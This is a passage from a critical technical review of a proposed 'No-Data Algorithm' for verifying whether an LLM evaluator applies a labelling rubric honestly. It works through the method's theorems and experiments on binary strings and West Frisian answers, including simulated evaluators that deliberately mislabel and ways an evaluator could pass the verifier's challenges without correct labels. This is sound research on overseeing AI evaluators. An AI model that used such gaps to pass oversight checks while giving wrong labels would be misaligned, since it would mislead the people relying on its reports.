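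| Relevant parts | Can x′ pass Challenge 1 and fail Challenge 2? | Can x′ pass Challenge 2 and fail Challenge 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item, no compound criteria | No | No |
| Whole item, some compound criteria | No | Yes |
| Each sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Every substring | Yes | Yes |

A remark in de Wynter's appendix suggests that the challenges compare parts of items rather than whole items. According to the remark, when a rubric has no compound criteria, an evaluator lying about σ will always pass Challenge 1 and fail Challenge 2. This could not happen if the challenges compared whole items, because they would then be the same test.

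Smaller parts make the two challenges different, but they can also make Challenge 1 very easy. In the earlier example with every substring, all four candidate strings passed it. An evaluator would then always pass when the verifier picked Challenge 1, so its chance of passing a round would be at least 1/2.

No reading supports the figure of 1/4. The chance of surviving a round is the average of p₁ and p₂, whether or not the challenges are related, so an unprepared evaluator with a 1/2 chance of passing each would survive half the rounds. Its chance would fall to 1/4 only if the verifier ran both checks and the evaluator's results on them were statistically independent. Statistical independence is a stronger condition than the one in the table. Even if each check can catch something the other misses, an evaluator that writes good Frisian will tend to pass both and one that writes nonsense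 will tend to fail both.

### When a failed challenge means a wrong label

The theorem assumes that the evaluator lies about an item if and only if it labels the item wrongly. This implies that every correctly labelled item passes and nearly every wrongly labelled item fails. The algorithm therefore never reverses a correct label, and a failure is an almost perfect sign of a wrong one. This information about f lets the formula turn labels chosen by coin toss into labels that are 99.2% accurate.

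The premise can be relaxed to see how much depends on it. Let a be the probability that a correctly labelled item fails the questioning, and b the probability that a wrongly labelled one does. The expected accuracy after flipping is

α + φ · [(1 − α)b − αa]

Setting a = 0 and b = 1 − (1/4)ʳ gives the theorem's formula. Suppose instead that half of all items fail, regardless of whether their labels are correct. If an evaluator with an accuracy of 80% labels 1,000 answers, the failures will include 400 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. Reversing all 500 lowers the accuracy to 50%, whereas the formula gives 99.7%. With φ = 0.1, the accuracy falls to 77%, whereas the formula gives 82.0%.

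The theorem also contradicts de Wynter's own argument that flipping cannot create information. With three rounds and φ = 1, it gives 63/64 (98.4%) even for an evaluator with zero accuracy, the case de Wynter calls unknowable.

If the premise were true, the success rate would also be an estimate of accuracy. Every correct label would pass, along with a share (1/4)ʳ of the wrong ones, so the expected success rate would be

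α + (1 − α)(1/4)ʳ

A success rate of 86% after three rounds would then imply an accuracy of 85.8%. In the first experiment, the decision tree was 62% accurate on in-phenomenon data, so by the same reasoning it should have succeeded on about 63% of the items, but it succeeded on all of them.

De Wynter accepts that the premise does not fit every evaluator, but treats correct labels that fail the challenges as out of scope. That is defensible for a measure of trust, but the accuracy theorem still requires *a* to be zero. If a knowledgeable classifier fails the challenges because it has no similar item to offer, the algorithm will reverse some of its correct labels.

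The paper also discusses the opposite case, an evaluator with low accuracy and a high success rate. De Wynter says such an evaluator is very probably "not lying; just wrong". This separates honesty from accuracy, whereas the theorem equates them. The company wants to know whether its evaluator's labels are right, but a high success rate doesn't distinguish an accurate evaluator from one that is honestly wrong.

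### What the verifier has to know

The proofs assume that the verifier makes no mistakes when it applies the criteria. Mistakes are likely for Frisian answers, and their effect depends on whether the verifier repeats them.

If the verifier misjudges each criterion 5% of the time, independently for x and x′, its two judgements on a criterion with the same true result will agree with probability 0.905. Two answers with the same six true results will therefore appear to match only about 55% of the time (0.905⁶ ≈ 0.55), and an honest evaluator would fail almost half of its rounds on Challenge 2. If the verifier instead makes the same mistake every time, for example by treating all Frisian sentences as grammatical, the mistake doesn't cause honest evaluators to fail, but the checks no longer test grammar.

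If a verifier does apply the criteria correctly and also knows σ, as it would in the Frisian case, it can label every answer itself, so the company has no need to question an evaluator.

The challenges give the same results for every possible σ, so they cannot show that the evaluator has learned the right one. A company might know, for instance, that editors consider six qualities but not how they weigh them. It could not use the challenges to check whether an evaluator had learned the editors' weighting. This limits the algorithm in the case where it could be most useful, since a verifier that already knows σ doesn't need the evaluator.

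If a good verifier is too slow or expensive to label everything, comparing its labels with the evaluator's on a sample would take fewer readings than the algorithm and give more information about accuracy. De Wynter notes that the algorithm is meant to calibrate an evaluator, so the set of items can be small. Native speakers could then act as the verifier on a sample, and the evaluator could label the rest. Once the speakers have applied the rubric to an answer, the all-six rule determines its reference label, which they could compare with the evaluator's label, as in an ordinary labelled test. That would take one reading per answer. Three rounds of questioning would take up to four, because the speakers would also have to read three versions of x′. For a sample of 738 answers, that is up to 2,952 readings instead of 738.

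The verifier could also be a language model, as in the Frisian experiment, where GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier. De Wynter anticipates the objection that this is circular and replies that the two were solving different problems, because the researchers tuned the verifier on the task it knew and then used it to examine an evaluator working on a task the evaluator did not know. This answers the objection for the experiment, but the tuning used human labels, which de Wynter acknowledges would be unavailable in practice. The reply also does not cover the case in which evaluator and verifier work on the same task and share the same misconceptions about Frisian grammar. De Wynter concedes that judging models with models depends strongly on the models, and that it raises the question of what the results measure.

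De Wynter also suggests that the verifier could calibrate itself by generating its own test items, since it knows which challenges will appear, but leaves this to future work. The company could do something similar by planting errors, but as with the Frisian recipe, it would have to know that each planted error broke a criterion.

### A guarantee that would hold

The exchange can support the narrower claim that the evaluator and the verifier apply the same criteria in the same way. A test of this claim must prevent the evaluator from choosing its own questions, because that choice lets a program pass by inserting blank lines.

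Suppose the verifier shows the evaluator an answer x and four other answers in random order, and the evaluator has to pick the only one that, according to the verifier, has the same rubric results as x. An evaluator that can't apply the criteria, and finds no other clue to the match, is right with probability 1/4. If each round uses a fresh set of four, it passes r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ. This is the figure in the lemma, and in this setup it is correct for an evaluator that can only guess. An evaluator that understands some of the criteria would do better, so the figure would not apply to it. In de Wynter's first experiment, the language model also had to choose from a short list (five strings), but it did so to supply an x′ for the challenges.

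The verifier could also simply ask for the evaluator's results on all six criteria and compare them with its own. If the two disagree on a share d of all answers, the probability that they agree on m answers drawn at random is about

(1 − d)ᵐ

With d = 5% and m = 59, this is 4.8%. If the evaluator's results match the verifier's on 59 random answers, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the two would disagree on less than 5% of all answers. This guarantee requires no reference labels and covers evaluators that understand only part of the rubric, but it requires the evaluator to use the same procedure on the test items as on the others.

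To get from agreement to accuracy, let e be the share of answers on which the verifier's rubric results are wrong. If the evaluator calculates its labels from its own results with the correct σ, a label can be wrong only when the evaluator disagrees with the verifier or the verifier is wrong. The evaluator's accuracy is therefore at least

1 − d − e

If d is 5% and e is 10%, the evaluator is at least 85% accurate. If e is unknown, the company can't calculate this lower limit. When the same model plays both parts, d may be close to zero without e being any smaller. More rounds of questioning measure d more precisely, but they neither measure nor reduce e.

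To estimate e, the company needs some answers whose correct rubric results it knows from another source, such as the small labelled set that Feng and colleagues require for their test.

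## Experiments with the No-Data Algorithm

The algorithm is meant for tasks without known correct labels, but de Wynter used two tasks that have them to test whether a high success rate goes with accurate labels. The first task uses strings of zeros and ones, and a short program computes their true labels. The second uses the West Frisian answers that four native speakers labelled. For the main evaluators, de Wynter measured accuracy in an ordinary labelled test, then ran the algorithm with three rounds per item and compared the results. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, covered only the strings, and de Wynter had added the Frisian experiment by September.

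### The two tasks

The string experiment has 498 in-phenomenon and 498 out-of-phenomenon test items, with equal numbers of both labels. The in-phenomenon rubric is the one from the worked example, which counts ones and looks for 10101. The out-of-phenomenon rubric has three different criteria: the string contains 111, ends with a one, and contains 110001. Both rubrics use a majority vote.

One evaluator was a decision tree, a simple classifier that sorts items through a series of yes-or-no tests. De Wynter trained it on labelled in-phenomenon strings. The other evaluator was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. De Wynter gave it the in-phenomenon rubric, the majority rule and five solved examples. On out-of-phenomenon strings, both evaluators still used what they had learned or read about the in-phenomenon rubric, while the verifier, a program that checks the criteria exactly, switched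 to the out-of-phenomenon rubric.

For the Frisian experiment, de Wynter used 515 of the 1,015 pairs as the test set. GPT-4.1 served as the verifier and as one evaluator. The second evaluator was Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small model with no known proficiency in Frisian. The in-phenomenon rubric consists of the six criteria described earlier. The out-of-phenomenon rubric requires that an answer:

- is in Dutch ("West Frisian Dutch");
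- does not break off early;
- refers to Dutch culture as often as possible;
- continues writing if there is no prompt;
- meets exactly one of the second and third criteria;
- ends with a marked summary or conclusion.

This time the evaluator received the out-of-phenomenon rubric, while the verifier continued to apply the in-phenomenon one.

Some failed challenges may reflect bad formatting rather than a misunderstanding of the rubric. If the software could not read a language model's output, it tried up to five times before substituting a random string in the first experiment or a label of 0 in the second.

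### What the success rate separated

GPT-4.1 passed all three rounds on 86.2% to 87.8% of the Frisian answers with the in-phenomenon rubric, but on only 1.2% to 1.4% with the other rubric. Its accuracy was 76.3% with the in-phenomenon rubric and 51.5%, about the same as guessing, with the other. A company that saw only the success rates would have trusted GPT-4.1 with the in-phenomenon rubric, where it was more accurate.

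The table gives results for all the evaluators. Each range in the table covers several runs with different flip probabilities, which should not affect the success rate. "Picking" means a language model chose the similar item x′ from a list, and "writing" means it composed one.

| Task and evaluator | Accuracy, in-phenomenon | Success rate, in-phenomenon | Accuracy, out-of-phenomenon | Success rate, out-of-phenomenon |
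|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisian, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 86.2–87.8% | 51.5% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Frisian, Qwen | about 55% | 34.2–35.0% | about 50% | 1.8–2.1% |
| Strings, decision tree | 62.2% | 100% | 54.2% | 4.8% |
| Strings, o3-mini, picking | 99.8% | 81.3% | 59.0–60.6% | 28% |
| Strings, o3-mini, writing | 99.8% | 53.8–55.4% | 59.0% | 26.3–28.7% |
| Strings, GPT-4o, picking | 60.1% | 28.7% | 55.8% | 10.8% |
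| Strings, GPT-4o, writing | 60.1% | 5.8–6.6% | 55.8% | 33.7–34.5% |
| Strings, DeepSeek, writing | 61.0% | 11.9–12.9% | 54.4% | 16.5–19.5% |
| Strings, Qwen, writing | 50.0% | 13.1–13.3% | 50.2% | 16.3% |

Qwen's Frisian accuracy is approximate because it comes from a run in which the algorithm had already reversed a few labels. DeepSeek and Qwen presumably wrote their own strings, since the o3-mini and GPT-4o figures in the same comparison match those from the runs in which those models wrote their own.

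The best evidence for the algorithm comes from comparing language models that had the correct rubric. On the Frisian answers, GPT-4.1 was more accurate than Qwen and had a much higher success rate. On the strings, o3-mini was far more accurate than the other three models and passed far more often. A link between accuracy and success is plausible because a model has to apply the criteria both to label an item and to find another with the same results.

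However, a given success rate does not correspond to any particular accuracy. When o3-mini wrote its own strings, its success rate was about 55%, although almost all its labels were right. GPT-4.1 had a success rate of about 87% but mislabelled almost a quarter of the Frisian answers. A company that required a success rate of 80% would have accepted GPT-4.1 and rejected o3-mini. To choose a sensible threshold, the company would need reference labels to learn how success rate relates to accuracy on its own task.

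The out-of-phenomenon results also vary more than the figures for GPT-4.1 suggest. By the lemma, an evaluator that lies about every item should pass all three rounds on 1.6% of them. GPT-4.1 is close to that figure, but o3-mini passed on 28% of the out-of-phenomenon strings, about 18 times the predicted rate. When GPT-4o wrote its own strings, it passed about six times as often with the wrong rubric as with the right one. DeepSeek and Qwen also did slightly better with the wrong one. All three models had low success rates with both rubrics, so a strict threshold would have rejected them, but a comparison of the two rates would have favoured the wrong rubric.

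### The decision tree and its simulated lies

De Wynter trained the decision tree to ensure that it learned both the rubric and the aggregator, but its 62.2% accuracy on in-phenomenon strings shows that it did not. Its accuracy may have been low because one criterion depends on whether the number of ones is even, which is hard to determine by testing a few digits. The tree still passed every challenge because a separate component found the similar strings.

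On the same strings, o3-mini picked its own similar items, passed 81.3% of the time and had an accuracy of 99.8%. The other evaluator passed more often but mislabelled 38% of the strings, so the success rates ranked the two in the wrong order.

De Wynter then simulated several ways the tree could lie about how it found a similar string. In all of these runs, the tree also deliberately gave the wrong label with a probability of 10%. The table gives the success rates with and without label flipping.

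| How the tree found x′ | In-phenomenon | Out-of-phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| With the usual component | 100% in both runs | 6.0% and 6.4% |
| By matching the rubric's results, but not necessarily the total rubric | 17.0% and 15.1% | 2.8% and 2.2% |
| By matching only the label | 0.6% and 0.2% | 3.0% and 2.8% |
| With a component that fails 10% of the time | 43.6% and 51.3% | 4.4% and 4.6% |

The first row confirms the gap in the proof. Reversing a tenth of the tree's labels lowered its accuracy to about 60%, but its success rate stayed at 100%, because neither challenge checks the label. The other rows show that the algorithm can detect a component that is bad at finding similar items. This is useful if the same skill produces the labels, as it may in a language model, but in this experiment the component that found similar items was separate from the one that produced the labels.

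The last row also shows how much small weaknesses can lower the success rate. A component that fails 10% of the time should pass three rounds with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. The measured rates correspond to failing 20% to 24% of the rounds, so something else must have caused failures too. De Wynter describes the success rate as very sensitive and dependent on how reliably an evaluator both labels and generates items, so a low rate could come from a problem with either.

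### Picking or writing a similar item

In the main string experiment, the software showed o3-mini five strings from the in-phenomenon training set, at least one of which was suitable, and asked it to pick the one that matched. De Wynter chose this design because performance was much worse when the model wrote a string itself. In a separate comparison, the models had to write a string, and the prompt told them to start with 0100 for convenience.

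Having to write a string instead of picking one lowered o3-mini's success rate from 81.3% to 55.4%, although its own labels were 99.8% accurate. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 28.7% to 5.8%. With φ = 0.1, the accuracy of the labels that the algorithm returned for o3-mini fell from 97.6% to 94.2%. This happened because more failures led to more reversals, and almost every reversal turned a correct label into a wrong one, not because o3-mini had become worse at labelling. The algorithm reversed 1.8% of the labels when o3-mini picked a string and 5.0% when it wrote one, and this increase accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy.

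A user could therefore raise an evaluator's success rate by making x′ easier to find, without changing any labels. For the same reason, we can't compare an evaluator that picks items from a list with one that writes its own.

### The accuracy theorem and the measured labels

The theorem predicts how accurate the labels should be after flipping. For GPT-4.1 on in-phenomenon answers, with α = 0.763, φ = 0.7 and three rounds, it gives

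1 − 0.237 × (1 − 0.7 + 0.7/64) = 92.6%

The measured accuracy was 72.4%. This is lower than the accuracy of the labels before the algorithm changed them, and about 20 percentage points below the theorem's lower bound once its inequality sign is corrected.

We can compare this with a simpler assumption, which is not part of de Wynter's analysis. Suppose a failed challenge is unrelated to whether the label is right, so the algorithm reverses correct and wrong labels at the same rate. If it reverses a share F of all labels, the accuracy becomes

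α(1 − F) + (1 − α)F

With φ = 0.7, the algorithm reversed 9.3% of the in-phenomenon labels, so the expected accuracy is 0.763 × 0.907 + 0.237 × 0.093, or 71.4%. The table compares both predictions with the measured results for GPT-4.1.

| Rubric and φ | Labels reversed | Theorem | Reversals unrelated to errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-phenomenon, 0.1 | 1.8% | 78.6% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
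| In-phenomenon, 0.3 | 4.9% | 83.3% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| In-phenomenon, 0.7 | 9.3% | 92.6% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Out-of-phenomenon, 0.1 | 9.1% | 56.3% | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| Out-of-phenomenon, 0.3 | 33.6% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
| Out-of-phenomenon, 0.7 | 70.3% | 84.9% | 49.4% | 49.3% |

Some of the remaining differences are due to chance. In the in-phenomenon run with φ = 0.7, the algorithm reversed about 48 of 515 labels. If it had picked them at random, the accuracy would have been between 69.3% and 73.5% in 95% of cases, so the measured 72.4% is consistent with random selection. For the out-of-phenomenon run with φ = 0.7, the range is 45.4% to 53.4%. That run is a weaker test of the assumption, because an accuracy that starts near 50% always stays there when labels are reversed at random, but it still rules out the theorem's 84.9%.

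These ranges are for the case where GPT-4.1 gave the same labels in the labelled test and in the run with flipping. If the model changed some labels between runs, the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The in-phenomenon results also show that the challenges missed many of the errors. GPT-4.1 mislabelled 23.7% of the answers but failed the questioning on only 12.2% of them. Even if every failure was on a mislabelled answer, 11.5% of the answers were mislabelled and still passed. At least 48% of the wrong labels therefore passed all three rounds, whereas the lemma allows 1.6%.

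A failed challenge was at most weak evidence that a particular answer's label was wrong. The 48 reversals reduced the number of correct labels by about 20, so about 34 of the reversed labels had been right and 14 wrong. Across the three in-phenomenon runs, about 28 of 82 reversed labels (34%) had been wrong, compared with 24% of all GPT-4.1's labels. The difference might be real, but the runs used the same answers, so they are not three independent tests. Most of the reversed labels had been right, so the company would have done better to keep them.

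At φ = 0.1, the final accuracy was 76.9%, close to the 76.3% from the labelled test. De Wynter presents such matches as evidence that the algorithm can recover the known accuracy. But the algorithm reversed only 1.8% of the labels in this run, so it could not have changed the accuracy by more than 1.8 points, and the match would have been exact if it had reversed none.

### When the algorithm reverses every failed label

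The string experiment offers a stricter test, because it includes runs in which the algorithm reversed every label that failed. De Wynter's table lists these runs under φ = 0, which should mean that the algorithm reversed none, but the counts show that the table uses φ for the probability of keeping a label. In the "φ = 0" run, o3-mini failed on 46.2% of the in-phenomenon strings, and the algorithm reversed the same share of the labels. In the "φ = 0.9" run, it reversed only about a tenth of the failed labels, and another table lists identical results for o3-mini under φ = 0.1.

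With the correct value, φ = 1, the theorem gives at least 99.2% for every model below.

| Evaluator and data | Before flipping | After reversing all failures | If reversals were unrelated to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, in-phenomenon | 99.8% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| o3-mini, out-of-phenomenon | 59.0% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek, in-phenomenon | 61.0% | 46.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek, out-of-phenomenon | 54.4% | 55.0% | 47.1% |
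| GPT-4o, in-phenomenon | 60.1% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o, out-of-phenomenon | 55.8% | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen, in-phenomenon | 50.0% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, out-of-phenomenon | 50.2% | 33.5% | 49.9% |

The first row most clearly contradicts the theorem's premise that evaluators fail only on items they mislabel. Almost all of o3-mini's labels were correct, so reversing the labels that failed made nearly half of the correct ones wrong.

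In some other rows, a failure was in fact evidence that the label was wrong. Reversing GPT-4o's failed labels on out-of-phenomenon strings raised its accuracy by 23 points, so about two-thirds of those labels must have been wrong. Qwen's Frisian results suggest the same. With φ = 0.7, the algorithm reversed 46% of Qwen's in-phenomenon labels, and accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.5% in the run with φ = 0.1.

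Qwen's out-of-phenomenon strings had the opposite result, with every label that passed the questioning being wrong. We can work this out from the F1 score, which is twice the number of items correctly labelled 1, divided by the number labelled 1 plus the number whose true label is 1. Before flipping, Qwen's accuracy of 50.2% and F1 score of 66.8% are what a model would get by labelling every string 1. After flipping, only the strings that had passed kept that label, and the F1 score was zero, so none of those strings had a true label of 1.

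With the same strings and the same verifier, a failure thus suggested that GPT-4o's label was wrong but that Qwen's was right. A user without reference labels would not know which case applied.

### What changing the rubric tests

The protocol is supposed to give the evaluator and the verifier the same rubric, but in the out-of-phenomenon condition they have different ones. GPT-4.1's success rate falls from about 87% to about 1% in that condition, which shows that the algorithm can detect a mismatch between rubrics. This could help a company notice that it had loaded the wrong instructions. Normally, though, a company would give both parties the same rubric and want to know whether the evaluator applies it well, which only the in-phenomenon results address.

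"Lying" is also an odd description of this condition, because GPT-4.1 received instructions for another task and the verifier marked its work by the original instructions. In slides for a talk, de Wynter instead describes the out-of-phenomenon case as incorrectly annotated data.

The Frisian version also has three criteria that no answer can meet together. The second forbids answers that break off early, the third requires references to Dutch culture, and the fifth requires an answer to meet exactly one of those two criteria. Because the prompt requires the evaluator to reject any answer that fails a criterion, a model that followed the rubric exactly would reject every answer.

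With equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers, the F1 scores suggest that GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every answer in the out-of-phenomenon labelled test and rejected nearly every answer during the questioning. Its F1 score fell from 67.2% in the labelled test to 16.4% in the run with φ = 0.1, where the algorithm reversed 9.1% of the labels, too few to explain the drop. Both strategies have an accuracy of about 50%, so the similar accuracies (51.5% and 50.7%) do not show that the algorithm reproduced the original labelling.

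### One model in both roles

Because GPT-4.1 was both evaluator and verifier, its high in-phenomenon success rate may partly reflect agreement with itself. In the labelled test, GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on single criteria 89.5% of the time on average. If it made these mistakes independently on x and x′, and equally often on all six criteria, two answers with the same true results would appear to match on all six only 29% of the time. But a success rate of 87% over three rounds corresponds to passing about 95% of single rounds, so the verifier must have repeated most of its mistakes on the second answer. This is unsurprising, since GPT-4.1 wrote x′ as a paraphrase of x and was asked to match its own list of results.

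Qwen was the only Frisian evaluator that differed from the verifier, and its success rate was about 35%. It probably knew less Frisian than GPT-4.1, but it may also have had different standards, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require an evaluator from another developer with about the same accuracy as GPT-4.1.

De Wynter answers the charge of circularity by saying that the two roles involved different problems. That answer applies only to the out-of-phenomenon case. In the in-phenomenon case, which produced the 86% to 88% figures, both roles used the same model and the same rubric.

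The reason to trust GPT-4.1 as a verifier also came from the native speakers' labels. De Wynter calibrated the prompts on labelled in-phenomenon data and cites the model's accuracy in the labelled test as evidence that it is reliable.

### Three labels

De Wynter also repeated the Frisian experiment with three labels instead of two, but without the separate runs that the theory requires for each label. The new aggregator gave one label to answers that met none of the criteria, another to those that met exactly one, and a third to those that met all of them. As printed, these definitions don't cover answers that meet more than one criterion but not all, so the software presumably used a different rule.

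In the labelled test, in-phenomenon accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The labels the algorithm returned were 66.0% accurate with φ = 0.1 and 39.5% accurate with φ = 0.7. The success rate again separated the two rubrics, at 35% to 39% in-phenomenon and below 1% out-of-phenomenon.

The drop from about 87% with two labels to less than 40% with three is hard to explain from the algorithm's definition. Neither challenge depends on the aggregator, so changing the number of labels should not affect the success rate. Perhaps the new labels changed how the model wrote its similar answers, since the prompt for writing them includes the label. It is also hard to explain why accuracy with flipping switched off fell from 67.0% to 46.8% between the runs listed under φ = 0.1 and φ = 0.7, since φ should have no effect without flipping.

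### Comparison with a panel

As a baseline, de Wynter combined the labels of a panel of three models, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen, once by averaging and once by majority vote. For three yes-or-no labels, an average above one half is the same as a majority, so averaging must have used a different cutoff or something other than plain labels. The panel's measure of trust was agreement between the three models.

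| Method | Accuracy, in-phenomenon | Measure of trust, in-phenomenon | Accuracy, out-of-phenomenon | Measure of trust, out-of-phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the No-Data Algorithm, φ = 0.1 | 76.9% | Success rate 86.2% | 50.7% | Success rate 1.2% |
| Panel, average | 80.6% | Kappa 0.39, agreement 72% | 50.1% | Kappa 0.0, agreement 37% |
| Panel, majority vote | 75.5% | Same | 61.6% | Same |

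In-phenomenon, the panel's labels were about as accurate as the algorithm's, and averaging did slightly better. De Wynter argues that the panel is nevertheless less useful, because a user would need reference labels to interpret its agreement. For example, its kappa of 0.39 counts as poor agreement, even though its labels were fairly accurate. Out-of-phenomenon, de Wynter sees a contradiction between the kappa of zero and the 37% agreement, which de Wynter calls moderate.

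With three models and two labels, at least one of the three pairs always agrees, so average pairwise agreement cannot be lower than 33%. An agreement of 37% is close to this minimum. Kappa and raw agreement both fell sharply when the rubric changed, so the panel would have flagged the out-of-phenomenon case as well. Like agreement, the algorithm's success rate needs calibration, as the results for o3-mini and the decision tree show. Neither measure gives the company an accuracy figure without labels, and models that share errors can agree on wrong answers.

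De Wynter also considers the majority vote's out-of-phenomenon accuracy of 61.6% impossibly high for evaluators that do not know the task, and takes it as a sign that panels are vulnerable to deception. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% margin for 515 answers is only about 4 points. But the two rubrics overlap, as de Wynter acknowledges. For example, both reject answers that break off early, so the wrong rubric can still give a model some information about the right labels.

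### Replications

Nobody appears to have published a replication with either the original models or 2026 ones. All the language models in the experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably be better at writing similar items and so could have higher success rates, but their labels might not improve as much. A replication would be most informative if it gave both parties the same rubric and reported accuracy separately for items that passed and items that failed.
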